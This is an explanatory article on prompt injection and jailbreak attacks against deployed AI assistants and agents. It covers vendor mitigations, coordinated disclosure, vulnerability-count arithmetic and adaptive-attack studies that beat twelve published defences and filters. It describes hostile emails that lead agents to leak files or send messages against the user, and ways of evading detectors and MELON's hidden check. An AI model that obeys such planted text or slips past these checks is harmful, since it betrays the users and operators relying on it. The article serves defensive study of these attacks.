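# AI attack research and defence in deployed products: how each drives the other

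## What an AI attack is and how a fix follows

Companies now sell AI systems that read their customers' email, search their files, browse the web and write their software. An attack on such a product is a deliberate attempt to make it work against the people who use it, run it or built it. Security researchers look for these attacks and report them to the vendor, the company that makes or operates the product. The vendor changes something, the researcher publishes an account, and other people study both the attack and the change, some hoping to get past the change.

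Software companies and outside researchers have dealt with each other this way for decades, but AI products have a new kind of weakness. A sentence in the input can make a product built on a language model go badly wrong even when its code has no mistakes, and fixing that is different from correcting a line of code.

### One hostile email

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's unread email. One message, from a stranger, includes text written for the assistant, telling it to find the worker's tax documents and forward them to an outside address. If the assistant follows this instruction, it leaks the documents, even though the worker made an ordinary request and clicked on nothing suspicious. The scenario comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes how the company defends the AI in its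 web browser.

The assistant can fail like this because the product joins the developer's instructions, the worker's request and the emails into one long input, and the model predicts what text should come next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 essay by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers learned to prevent SQL injection with a form of query that makes the database treat whatever the visitor types as data. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, and OpenAI thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

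In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material an AI system reads, and the text makes the system act against its user's wishes. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the system, only a way to put text where the system will read it, such as an email, a web page, a shared document, a calendar invitation or a review on a shopping site.

The damage depends on what the product can do. A chatbot that only writes summaries can mislead its reader, while an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code, can carry out the hostile instruction. In one of OpenAI's own tests, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Even a product with no email tool can leak private data. *How Microsoft defends against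 indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes answers that contain an image with private data in its web address. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents a vulnerability in a deployed product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, where an email alone could cause a leak of internal data.

### Who attacks and who suffers

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse, and the attacker is the user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a prompt injection, in which the attacker defeats the user's intent rather than the model designer's. A jailbreak mostly threatens the public, if the answer is dangerous, and embarrasses the company whose product gave it. Prompt injections harm particular users, who can lose private data or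 have someone else delete their files and write their messages.

Not all vendors use these terms the same way. Microsoft calls the hostile email "indirect" prompt injection and an attack by the user "direct" prompt injection, so one company's count of prompt injections may include attacks that another would count as jailbreaks.

AI products also have the flaws of ordinary software. With missing authorisation, a server carries out a request without checking whether the sender is allowed to make it. With command injection, a program passes outside text to the operating system, which runs it as a command. An attacker can exploit either flaw without fooling a model. In January 2026 The Hacker News, a security news site, reported several flaws in The Librarian, an AI personal assistant, that could let an attacker reach the administrator console and the cloud systems behind it. Such flaws can expose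 the operator and everyone whose data the server holds, including customers who never asked the AI anything.

In practice, an attack can combine these categories. The Hacker News also described a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can run commands on a programmer's computer. A prompt injection gave the attacker a way in, and the attacker could then take control of the machine because the editor trusted certain built-in commands too much. The vendor can fix the command handling with an ordinary code change, but the model remains susceptible to hostile text.

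### From discovery to the next attack

Before a flaw can be fixed, someone has to find it. The finder may be an academic, a security company, a hobbyist or a member of the vendor's own staff, and stands to gain a paper, publicity that helps to sell a product, or money. Some vendors run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Its terms influence which flaws people look for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a bounty that rewards researchers for showing a realistic way a prompt injection could expose a user's data, so a trick that only makes the model say something silly would presumably earn nothing.

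The finder then reports the flaw privately to the vendor and allows a set time to fix it before publication, a practice called coordinated disclosure. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps to coordinate such cases, presents the practice as a way to reduce the adversary's advantage during the repair. In return for waiting, the finder gets cooperation, credit and, where the vendor promises it, protection from legal action. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners in four countries suggest in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) that vendors acknowledge a report within two or three business days. The agencies are wary of long embargoes because criminals may find the same flaw on their own and anyone who knows about it may leak it.

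The vendor then triages the report, deciding whether it is accurate, whether it describes a security flaw, and how soon to act. This takes more judgement for AI products, because every email an assistant summarises is supposed to influence its output. Microsoft therefore counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it. A triage team could argue either way about whether this is a vulnerability.

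Vendors benefit from defining an attack narrowly, because they don't have to spend engineering time on reports they reject. The security company XM Cyber found ways for a user with minimal permissions on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI systems, to take over much more powerful accounts. Google said the services were "working as intended", according to The Hacker News. Publicity counters this incentive. CERT/CC observes that a brand name doesn't make a flaw more dangerous, but the attention can force a vendor to prioritise it.

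Security teams also rank flaws by CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 commonly given to published vulnerabilities. Under version 3, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that the score does not measure risk. When a vendor gives no details, NVD assumes the worst and assigns a 10, so a top score can result from missing information.

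Once the vendor accepts a report, it changes the product. Sometimes it can remove the flaw outright. For prompt injection, the change is usually a mitigation, which makes an attack harder or less harmful without removing the underlying weakness. When the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an image-based leak like the one described above, Microsoft blocked the route by which the data left, and then related routes such as certain untrusted links, but hostile text could still reach the model. CISA recommends that vendors look beyond the reported case, as Microsoft did, and let the finder check the fix.

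The vendor then publishes an advisory and the finder a fuller account, ideally on a date both have agreed. The flaw may also get a CVE, an entry with its own identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the organisation closest to the product, often its maker, gets the first chance to assign the identifier, and nobody may reject a flaw solely because it involves AI. The Program does expect a security impact, which probably keeps many jailbreaks out of the catalogue. Once the flaw is public, the finder gets credit for it. Customers learn what to install or switch off, and rival vendors learn what to check in their own products, but attackers also learn a method they can use.

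Some readers will try that method on a similar product. Others will look for a patch bypass, a new attack that reaches the same goal after the vendor has fixed the first one. A bypass can bring a researcher a second paper and perhaps a second bounty, and the vendor has to return to triage. Once somebody has packaged a technique, imitators need little skill. In a separate investigation, Microsoft identified 31 companies that had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons so that a visitor's assistant would remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools made this very easy. These were businesses looking for favourable recommendations, which suggests that a technique can spread well beyond the people who study it.

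The whole cycle of attack and fix can also happen inside one company, with no outside reporter and no embargo to negotiate. OpenAI trained an AI attacker to invent prompt injections against its browser agent. When the attacker came up with a new class of injections, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist them and released it to users.

### Where a vendor can respond

A vendor can intervene in four places: the model, the text that goes into and out of it, the actions the product can take, and the design of the whole system.

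Training changes the model itself. The vendor exposes it to many attacks and teaches it to stick to the user's task, as OpenAI did with its browser agent. Each round takes computing power and time, and does not guarantee protection against attacks unlike those in the training material.

A filter is a separate program that scans incoming text for signs of an injection or checks the answer before it goes out. Microsoft offers customers one called Prompt Shields, and OpenAI values its automated monitors because it can update them quickly when a new attack appears. A strict filter blocks some harmless messages and can still miss hostile ones, because attackers can reword them in endless ways.

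A vendor that restricts what the product may do accepts that some hostile text will get through. It can deny the assistant access to sensitive files, keep it logged out of websites, or require the user to approve each email before the assistant sends it. These restrictions make the assistant less convenient, because it does less or interrupts the user more.

Redesign changes how the parts fit together so that text from a stranger cannot control a powerful tool. David C passes on a simple rule from a discussion among developers: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the inbox assistant could not forward files while reading mail from outside. The change takes engineering work and removes useful features, since customers want an agent largely because it can read what others send and act on it.

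Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which lower the odds of a successful attack, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model produces. Filters and training are probabilistic, while hard restrictions and suitable designs can be deterministic. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are possible, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to detect prompt injection with certainty.

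### Who installs the fix

How soon a fix protects customers depends on whose computers run the product. A hosted service runs on the vendor's machines and customers reach it over the internet, so everyone has the new version once the vendor updates its systems. This can take a day for a filter or a blocked link. A retrained model takes longer to prepare, but customers still don't have to install anything. CERT/CC says a cloud provider can be both the vendor and the deployer, the party that puts a fix into service.

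With self-hosted software, the vendor and the deployer are different organisations. After the vendor releases a fix, each customer must still notice the advisory, weigh it against other jobs, test the new version and install it. Until then, attackers can read about a vulnerability that is still present in the customer's system.

Customers of hosted services, however, may never hear of the flaw. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft acknowledged that cloud providers used to keep quiet about flaws they had fixed unless customers had to act. It announced that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers need do nothing. Notice can still lag behind the fix. Microsoft fixed several flaws in its Azure Machine Learning service on 9 May 2024, after outside firms including Wiz had found them, and posted its account on 17 June (Microsoft, 2024).

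### What the evidence has to settle

A vendor that blocks one attack route after a public demonstration has responded to it, but the next attacker may need no more effort than the last. Finding out whether the defences have improved requires testing them with new attacks.

It is also uncertain whether the market is well informed. Much of buyers' information comes from vendors, who want to reassure them, and from security companies, which want to sell them protection. A fix to a hosted product may also leave no public record.

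The number of reported vulnerabilities is rising. Products may be getting less secure, or there may just be more products and more people searching them for flaws. The count also depends on the rules for recording vulnerabilities. Under its 2024 decision, Microsoft catalogues flaws that it would previously have fixed without announcing them. The CVE Program also allows a new identifier when a fix proves incomplete, so the same weakness can be counted more than once.

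## Why theory favours the attacker and expects more discoveries

Some beliefs about AI attacks rest more on argument than on data. An attacker who can study a defence and keep trying should usually get through eventually, and simple arithmetic shows that reports of flaws can multiply while each product gets safer. Economists and security researchers have also argued for two decades about whether finding and publishing flaws does any good. All of these arguments depend on premises that hold for only some AI products.

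### The vendor moves first

A vendor has to choose a defence before it knows which attacks will come. The attacker can then examine the defence, or at least test it, and choose an attack to suit. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that cipher designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works, and rely only on the secrecy of the key. Nasr and colleagues started from the same assumption about language models when they attacked 12 published defences.

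The order of moves can decide whether an attack succeeds, even when the available filters and attacks stay the same. Suppose a vendor can run only one of two filters, and each filter blocks an attack that the other lets through. If the vendor commits first, the attacker can always choose the attack that gets through, but if the attacker had to commit first, the vendor could always choose the filter that blocks that attack.

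A static attack comes from a fixed list written without regard to the defence being tested. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the attack in response to that defence. An attacker who is free to choose can always use the best attack on the fixed list and may find a better one, so a static test shows only the least that an attacker could achieve.

Attackers can adapt without inside knowledge. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the whole model, attackers who see its answers and the probabilities behind them, and attackers who see only the finished answer. Even the last kind can try several prompts, keep whichever came closest to working, and vary it.

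Kerckhoffs's assumption fits less well when the defence keeps changing. The vendor of a hosted product can change a filter overnight without telling anyone, limit how many requests an account may send, and close accounts that look hostile. In the example above, a vendor that switched between the two filters at random would halve the attacker's chances on any one try.

Limits on requests especially hinder automated attacks. One well-known method needs 500 rounds of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a hostile phrase of 20 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At 1,000 queries a day, that would take more than eight months, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignore such obstacles. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and ask whether a defence works at all, so a vendor can't use their argument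 to judge how much protection a limit provides.

The protection probably varies a lot. Someone attempting a jailbreak has to use an account, which the vendor can close. The sender of a hostile email has no account with the victim's assistant, but can open one elsewhere, practise there and send only the finished version. An attacker may also practise on a different model and hope that the attack works on the target too. Self-hosted software presents almost no obstacles, because the attacker can install a copy and test it without limit.

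A secret filter is also a poor substitute for a secret key. A cryptographer can calculate how many keys an attacker would have to try, but nobody can calculate how many attempts it would take to get past a filter that may have a gap almost anywhere. Nasr and colleagues similarly distinguish codes that no existing computer could break from a defence that a cluster of rented machines can break in a day.

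The vendor of a hosted product can change the defence once it notices an attack. This limits how long the attacker's advantage lasts, but the attacker can still steal many documents before the vendor notices.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Language models receive their instructions and the material they read in one stream of tokens and can't reliably distinguish the two, which increases the attacker's advantage from moving second. Databases and processors already handled instructions differently from data, as David C points out, so engineers could fix older weaknesses such as SQL injection by enforcing that difference. Some Arm processors, for example, tag regions of memory with their purpose and enforce those tags, but current language models have no comparable mechanism.

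Developers try to add a distinction between instructions and data by marking a document's text as data, or by training the model to rank the developer's instructions above anything in the document that looks like an instruction. Both methods can make attacks harder, but the model processes the marks as more text, and nothing guarantees that it will act on them.

David C prefers to compare prompt injection with an older problem, the confused deputy, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with high privileges into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no repair removes the risk.

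This argument is about guarantees, so it doesn't imply that every attack will work. A well-trained model might ignore hostile text in all but a tiny fraction of cases. The argument is also limited to current models, since a future design might carry instructions in a separate channel.

In the meantime, a product can limit the harm even if its model remains vulnerable. For the assistant that summarises a worker's inbox, ordinary code could set the steps before the model reads any mail: fetch the messages, write a summary and show it to the worker. A hostile email could still spoil the summary, but it couldn't make the assistant forward a tax document, because the code would block any step outside the list. David C recommends such deterministic safeguards and credits researchers at Google and ETH Zurich with one of the first major publications on the approach, in 2025. A designer who leaves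 them out should assume that the worst case is the same as giving the attacker the tools directly.

Such a design works well when the user's request settles the steps in advance. If the worker instead asks the assistant to "do whatever the client wants in her last email", the steps depend on the email, and the code can't distinguish the client's real request from one an attacker planted. The vendor must then refuse the task, ask the worker to confirm each step, or accept some risk. David C concludes that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

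SQL injection became common as websites came to depend on databases, and it peaked around 2010. Although the problem had a proper fix, it took about a decade of break-ins before safer defaults made it rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies put language models into most of their applications.

### What repeated attempts can achieve

Suppose that training and filters have made a successful injection rare. Let p be the attack success rate per attempt, meaning the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

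1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1% and the attacker makes 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the vendor improves the defence tenfold, so that p is 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts for the same chance and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Making that many attempts is a real obstacle for an attacker who has to write each one by hand, but it hardly matters to one who sends email in bulk.

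Independence is a strong assumption, though. At one extreme, if a model always treats the same message the same way, sending it 100 times leaves the attacker's chance at 1%.

Products also differ in how vulnerable they are. If half of all assistants have a weakness that gives each attempt a 2% chance of success, and the other half are immune, the average chance is still 1%. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen assistant succeeds about 43% of the time, because no number of attempts will work on the immune half.

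But the formula understates the danger when the attacker learns from each failure, because the fiftieth attempt should then have a better chance of success than the first.

Failures can also give the attacker away. David C advises vendors to watch for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Suppose each attempt has a probability p = 1% of succeeding, each failure has a probability q = 5% of getting the attacker banned, and the attacker can keep trying until then. The probability of succeeding before a ban is p / (p + (1 − p)q), or about 17%. Even a modest monitor can therefore greatly reduce the attacker's chance of success. But an attacker who can use ten accounts in turn, with the same odds on each, has about an 84% chance of succeeding.

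The calculation is simpler for an attacker who doesn't care which victims the attack works on. Sending one message to each of a million assistants, at a success rate of 0.1%, produces 1,000 successes on average. The average is the same even if the attempts tend to succeed or fail together, but the actual number is then more likely to be far above or below 1,000.

Defenders have to worry about different flaws as well as repeated attempts at one of them. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla recounts how the security researcher Ross Anderson used a reliability model to argue that a large number of obscure flaws favours the attacker, who needs to find only one while the defender needs to find them all. If a product has 1,000 equally obscure flaws and the vendor has found 100, the chance that the vendor already knows about the one an attacker finds is only 10%.

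### Why the total can rise while products improve

The number of flaws people find in a year equals the number of products in use multiplied by the average number found in each, so the total can rise even as the average falls. If researchers find two flaws in each of 100 AI products, the total is 200. If a few years later there are 1,000 products and researchers find an average of only half a flaw in each, the total is 500.

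| Situation | Products | Flaws found per product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Many more products, fewer flaws in each | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| No new products, more flaws in each | 100 | 5 | 500 |

A total of 500 could therefore reflect either great improvement or serious decline. The total may still matter to a buyer, because a company that used one product at the start and now uses ten has gone from two expected flaws to five, even though each product is better than the old one.

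The arithmetic is true by definition, so it can't establish what actually happened. Even the fall from 2 to 0.5 might be misleading. If the number of researchers hasn't grown with the number of products, each product gets less attention, and some flaws will go unreported. The number of flaws found in a product depends on how many it contains and what share people find. New features affect how many it contains. The share found depends on how hard people look and how much effort each discovery takes.

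A new feature gives people more code to search for flaws and may make old code matter more. In *Milk or Wine*, their 2006 study of the OpenBSD operating system, Ozment and Schechter found the highest density of reported flaws in a release that had added encryption software, with 33 per million new or changed lines against an average of 6.6. They suspected that the encryption features had attracted flaw hunters, so the code may have been no worse than the rest. An AI product that gains the power to send email would attract similar interest, and behaviour that used to be a curiosity would become a security flaw.

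Search effort is hard to measure. Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports don't record how many people looked, for how long, or how skilled they were. Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which was also what needed explaining. In Rescorla's data, the rate of discovery seemed to rise for a while after a program's release, perhaps because more people were using the program and might find flaws. One enthusiastic search can also distort a month's figures. In one month, nine of the 51 reported flaws were in a single program, Bugzilla.

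Lower search costs should also lead to more discoveries. If researchers will spend $100,000 on a product and each flaw costs $50,000 to find, they will find two. If better tools reduce the cost to $10,000, they will find ten for the same money, provided the product has that many. Discoveries can therefore rise even if code gets no worse, and they will include flaws that have been there for years. By October 2025, AI agents could find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human intervention, according to *SoK*, a review of the evidence on such systems by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026). Lower costs probably increase effort too, because people who couldn't afford to search before now can.

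A count can also miss improvements. OpenBSD's developers added protections that made many flaws less harmful without removing them, and Ozment and Schechter warn that their count does not reflect this. Many defences against prompt injection work the same way. If a vendor stops a hijacked assistant from sending files, researchers can keep reporting ways to hijack it, and the count will stay as high as before.

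### Whether publishing a flaw helps

A vendor that delays a patch saves some expense and disruption, while its customers bear most of the losses from any attack in the meantime. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body, such as CERT/CC, that decides how long to keep a flaw secret while the vendor works on it. Without intervention, the vendor in the model usually patches later than would be best for society. The public body can therefore improve the outcome by shortening the period of secrecy, but if it publishes too early, customers face attacks with no patch to install.

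Rescorla tried to weigh the harm of publication against the benefit. Publishing a flaw causes some attacks on people who haven't installed the fix. Call their cost C_pub. If the finder says nothing, there may be no attacks at all. But with probability p_r, criminals discover the flaw for themselves. They then exploit it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, before it becomes public anyway and causes the same C_pub. Publishing reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

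p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Suppose the public attacks would cost $100 million and the secret ones $20 million. Publication is then worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery is above 83%. The real chance may be much lower. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. At that rate, the chance over ten years would be only about 44%.

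Even if criminals are certain to find the flaw eventually, it is better to suffer the attacks later than now. Rescorla calculated that, with future costs discounted at 3% a year, the criminals' head start would have to make the total damage about 12% worse for immediate publication to be the better choice.

The calculation leaves out much of the case for disclosure. Rescorla ignored the possibility that embarrassment makes vendors write better software, because there was no good evidence for it. The comparison also assumes that a flaw stays unfixed unless someone publishes it. Rescorla conceded that finding flaws might be worthwhile if vendors could fix them without revealing them, though attackers may be able to work out what a patch changed.

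*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents another model, which also accounts for how hard it is for the attacker to find flaws. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when the attacker can easily find an unknown flaw. The intuition is that secrecy protects very little if criminals could easily have found the flaw themselves. If AI makes searching easier for criminals too, the case for disclosure gets stronger.

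### Whether the flaws run out

Fixing flaws one by one does more good when there are few of them. Each fix removes a noticeable part of the danger in a program with 50 flaws, but almost none in a program with 50,000. Two people searching separately will also often find the same flaw among 50, but rarely among 50,000.

Rescorla used a public US database of vulnerabilities to check whether the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking. If it was, people should have found fewer flaws as a program got older. Four widely used systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, showed no reliable decline. Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. An analysis of all the data, which was biased towards finding a decline, suggested that it would take roughly two and a half to three and a half years to find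 half of the flaws. The data were also consistent with no shrinkage at all.

Ozment and Schechter had better dates and reached a different answer. They used OpenBSD's source code history to find when each flaw first appeared, and tracked the flaws already in the 1998 version for seven and a half years. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end of the period. Progress was still slow, since half of the old flaws that people found took at least 2.6 years to find. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had predicted a faster decline from a smaller data set.

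The OpenBSD result warrants caution because the developers were unusually serious about security, which is partly why Ozment and Schechter chose the project, and because some of the fall could reflect people losing interest in old code. Both studies could be right, since a determined team may be able to work through the flaws in a stable body of code while most software shows no such progress.

New code also adds new flaws. Of the 140 flaws reported in OpenBSD during the study, 53 came with versions released after the one the study started from. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the analysis to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. They found that both had become more secure with age, but that today's developers didn't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

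Lbath and colleagues still regard it as an open question in 2026 whether finding flaws depletes the supply. Some people now expect AI tools to search existing code until few flaws remain. This is plausible for old code that rarely changes, but much less so for products that gain new features every month.

### From operating systems to language models

The depletion argument applies well to the ordinary software in an AI product. If a server fails to check who is making a request, a programmer can remove that flaw by adding the check. The server has a limited amount of code, and people can work through it.

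The same idea makes little sense for prompt injection. The endless possible wordings of a hostile instruction all exploit one weakness, so there are no separate flaws to use up.

Models also change much faster than operating systems. Ozment and Schechter found that at least 61% of the code in the last version of OpenBSD they studied was unchanged from the first. A vendor, however, can replace a model entirely. Attacks that failed on the old model may work on the new one, and years of testing the old model may provide little information about its replacement.

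Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order, so two searchers seldom find the same one. AI attacks seem likely to break this assumption, because many products share the same few models and the same basic design, and a researcher who reads about a leak in one assistant will naturally try the same attack on the others. In coordinated disclosure, as Lbath and colleagues observe, keeping a flaw secret for 90 days makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it in that time. If several AI tools are searching the same code, somebody else may well find it.

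The case for publishing a flaw is stronger when the vendor hosts the product. Much of the harm in Rescorla's model comes from customers who are slow to install a fix. If a vendor updates a hosted assistant before anyone publishes the flaw, no customer still has the old version, and publication adds little danger for them. It mainly endangers users of rival products with the same weakness, whose vendors may not have heard about it.

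Rescorla's scepticism also applied only to finding new examples of familiar kinds of flaw, not to research into new kinds. The first demonstration that an email could make an assistant act against its user would count as research into a new kind, but the fiftieth, on yet another assistant, probably wouldn't.

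## Laboratory tests of published defences

Researchers have published many defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, but tested most of them with static attacks, which are not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 of these defences with adaptive attacks. They released the results in October 2025 and published them at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Most of the 12 defences had been published with reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

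### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses marks to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. RPO adds automatically optimised wording to stop jailbreaks.

Three more train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign against prompt injection. Four are filters. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a hidden check. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model still tries to take the same actions, the instruction to take them probably came from the material it was reading, and MELON flags an attack.

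All the attackers followed the same loop. They proposed some hostile text, scored how close it came to the goal, kept the most promising versions and used them to write the next ones. Nasr and colleagues tried four ways of doing this:

- A gradient-based attacker looks inside the model and calculates which changes in wording would make the desired output more likely.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that gets further training after each batch of attempts, so it improves against the particular defence it faces.
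- A search attacker asks one language model to rewrite the best attempts so far and another to grade the results from 1 to 10. It could make up to 800 queries per test case.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers ran only the attacks they expected to work. The table gives their main automated results. The attack success rate here is the share of test cases in which the attacker reached the goal before running out of attempts.

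| Kind of defence | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector | above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | above 90% |
| | Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | 100% |
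| | MELON | 95% |

The static result for MetaSecAlign had been 2%. Nasr and colleagues blame the training method, which relied on a fixed set of attacks. The filters struggled because many successful attacks read like ordinary office notes.

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74% with no defence to 39%. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, since they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

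### Two prompting defences up close

Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office with email, calendars and chat. Each test case pairs a user's task with a prompt injection. AgentDojo's own fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. People in the contest found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

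These figures hide large differences between the underlying models, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show.

| Model | Defence | Static attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% |
| | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% |
| | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% |

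The 1% result came from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini, Spotlighting made almost no difference even to the static attack, and the search typically needed only 14 queries to get past it. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked, so a static test would have shown no difference between the defended and undefended versions. Against the search, however, Spotlighting reduced the success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

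In the contest's Spotlighting challenge, 44% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fewer than 1% did against GPT-5 Mini. Even a low success rate was enough to break the defence, because hundreds of people could keep trying. In 29 cases, people and the automated search attacked the same defence on the same model and task. At least one person succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

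That comparison somewhat favours the humans, since it compares a large group of people with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### Knowing the defence and learning from failure

Researchers call an attack "adaptive" if the attacker knows how the defence works or refines the attack by querying the target repeatedly, and *PIPETTE* (2026) separates these two senses. In tests of the defence MELON, a search that used repeated queries succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama-3.3 70B without any information about MELON. Once the researchers gave it a full description, it found a way to make the hostile text behave differently during MELON's second run, and the rate rose to 95%.

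An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), tested eight defences on agents built from two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. In its 100 test cases, text like an email or a review contained hostile instructions for the agent to take a harmful action, such as making a payment, or to send out private data. The attackers had full access to the agent, the defence and the prompts from the start. They used an optimisation program to add strings of characters that pushed the agent towards the harmful action and, where necessary, made a detector classify the text as safe.

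The optimised attacks beat every defence in more than half of the cases. One detector had flagged 61% of the original attacks on the Vicuna agent but flagged only 1% of the optimised ones. The optimised attacks also succeeded far more often against the defended Llama agent than the original attacks had against the undefended one, where they succeeded in just 9% of cases. Because the attacks had changed too, this doesn't mean the defences were harmful, but it does show that the 9% figure was a poor measure of the agent's security. Zhan and colleagues also had more access to the models they tested than an outsider would have to a hosted commercial model.

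In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested newer models without inside access. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as attacker and defender in 21 scenarios. In one, the defender had to protect a password; in another, it had to ignore a forged review score. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies, while the defender had no memory of previous rounds.

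In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% of matches against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, the success rates were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still rising when the researchers stopped. These figures come from a revised version of the paper, while the abstract that Jain and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.

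Giving an attacker 15 tries instead of one is bound to raise its success rate somewhat, so Jain and colleagues checked whether learning from earlier tries also mattered. In three of the scenarios, they gave every attacker 15 tries but let only some see their previous attempts. Those attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 matches, and the others succeeded in none.

Memory also helped defenders. In a separate comparison, the attack success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender could remember earlier rounds. An email attacker could avoid this disadvantage if the assistant treats each message as a new task.

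Jain and colleagues also replayed successful sequences of attacks, which worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but only 12% on a different one. An attacker who practises on one model therefore can't count on success against another, though attacks transferred much better between some models than others. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but only 6 of 114 worked in the reverse direction.

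The gap between the first and fifteenth rounds is partly due to the design, because the researchers revised the scenarios during development so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. The models had no real tools, so an attack succeeded when the defender wrote something it shouldn't have, such as the password.

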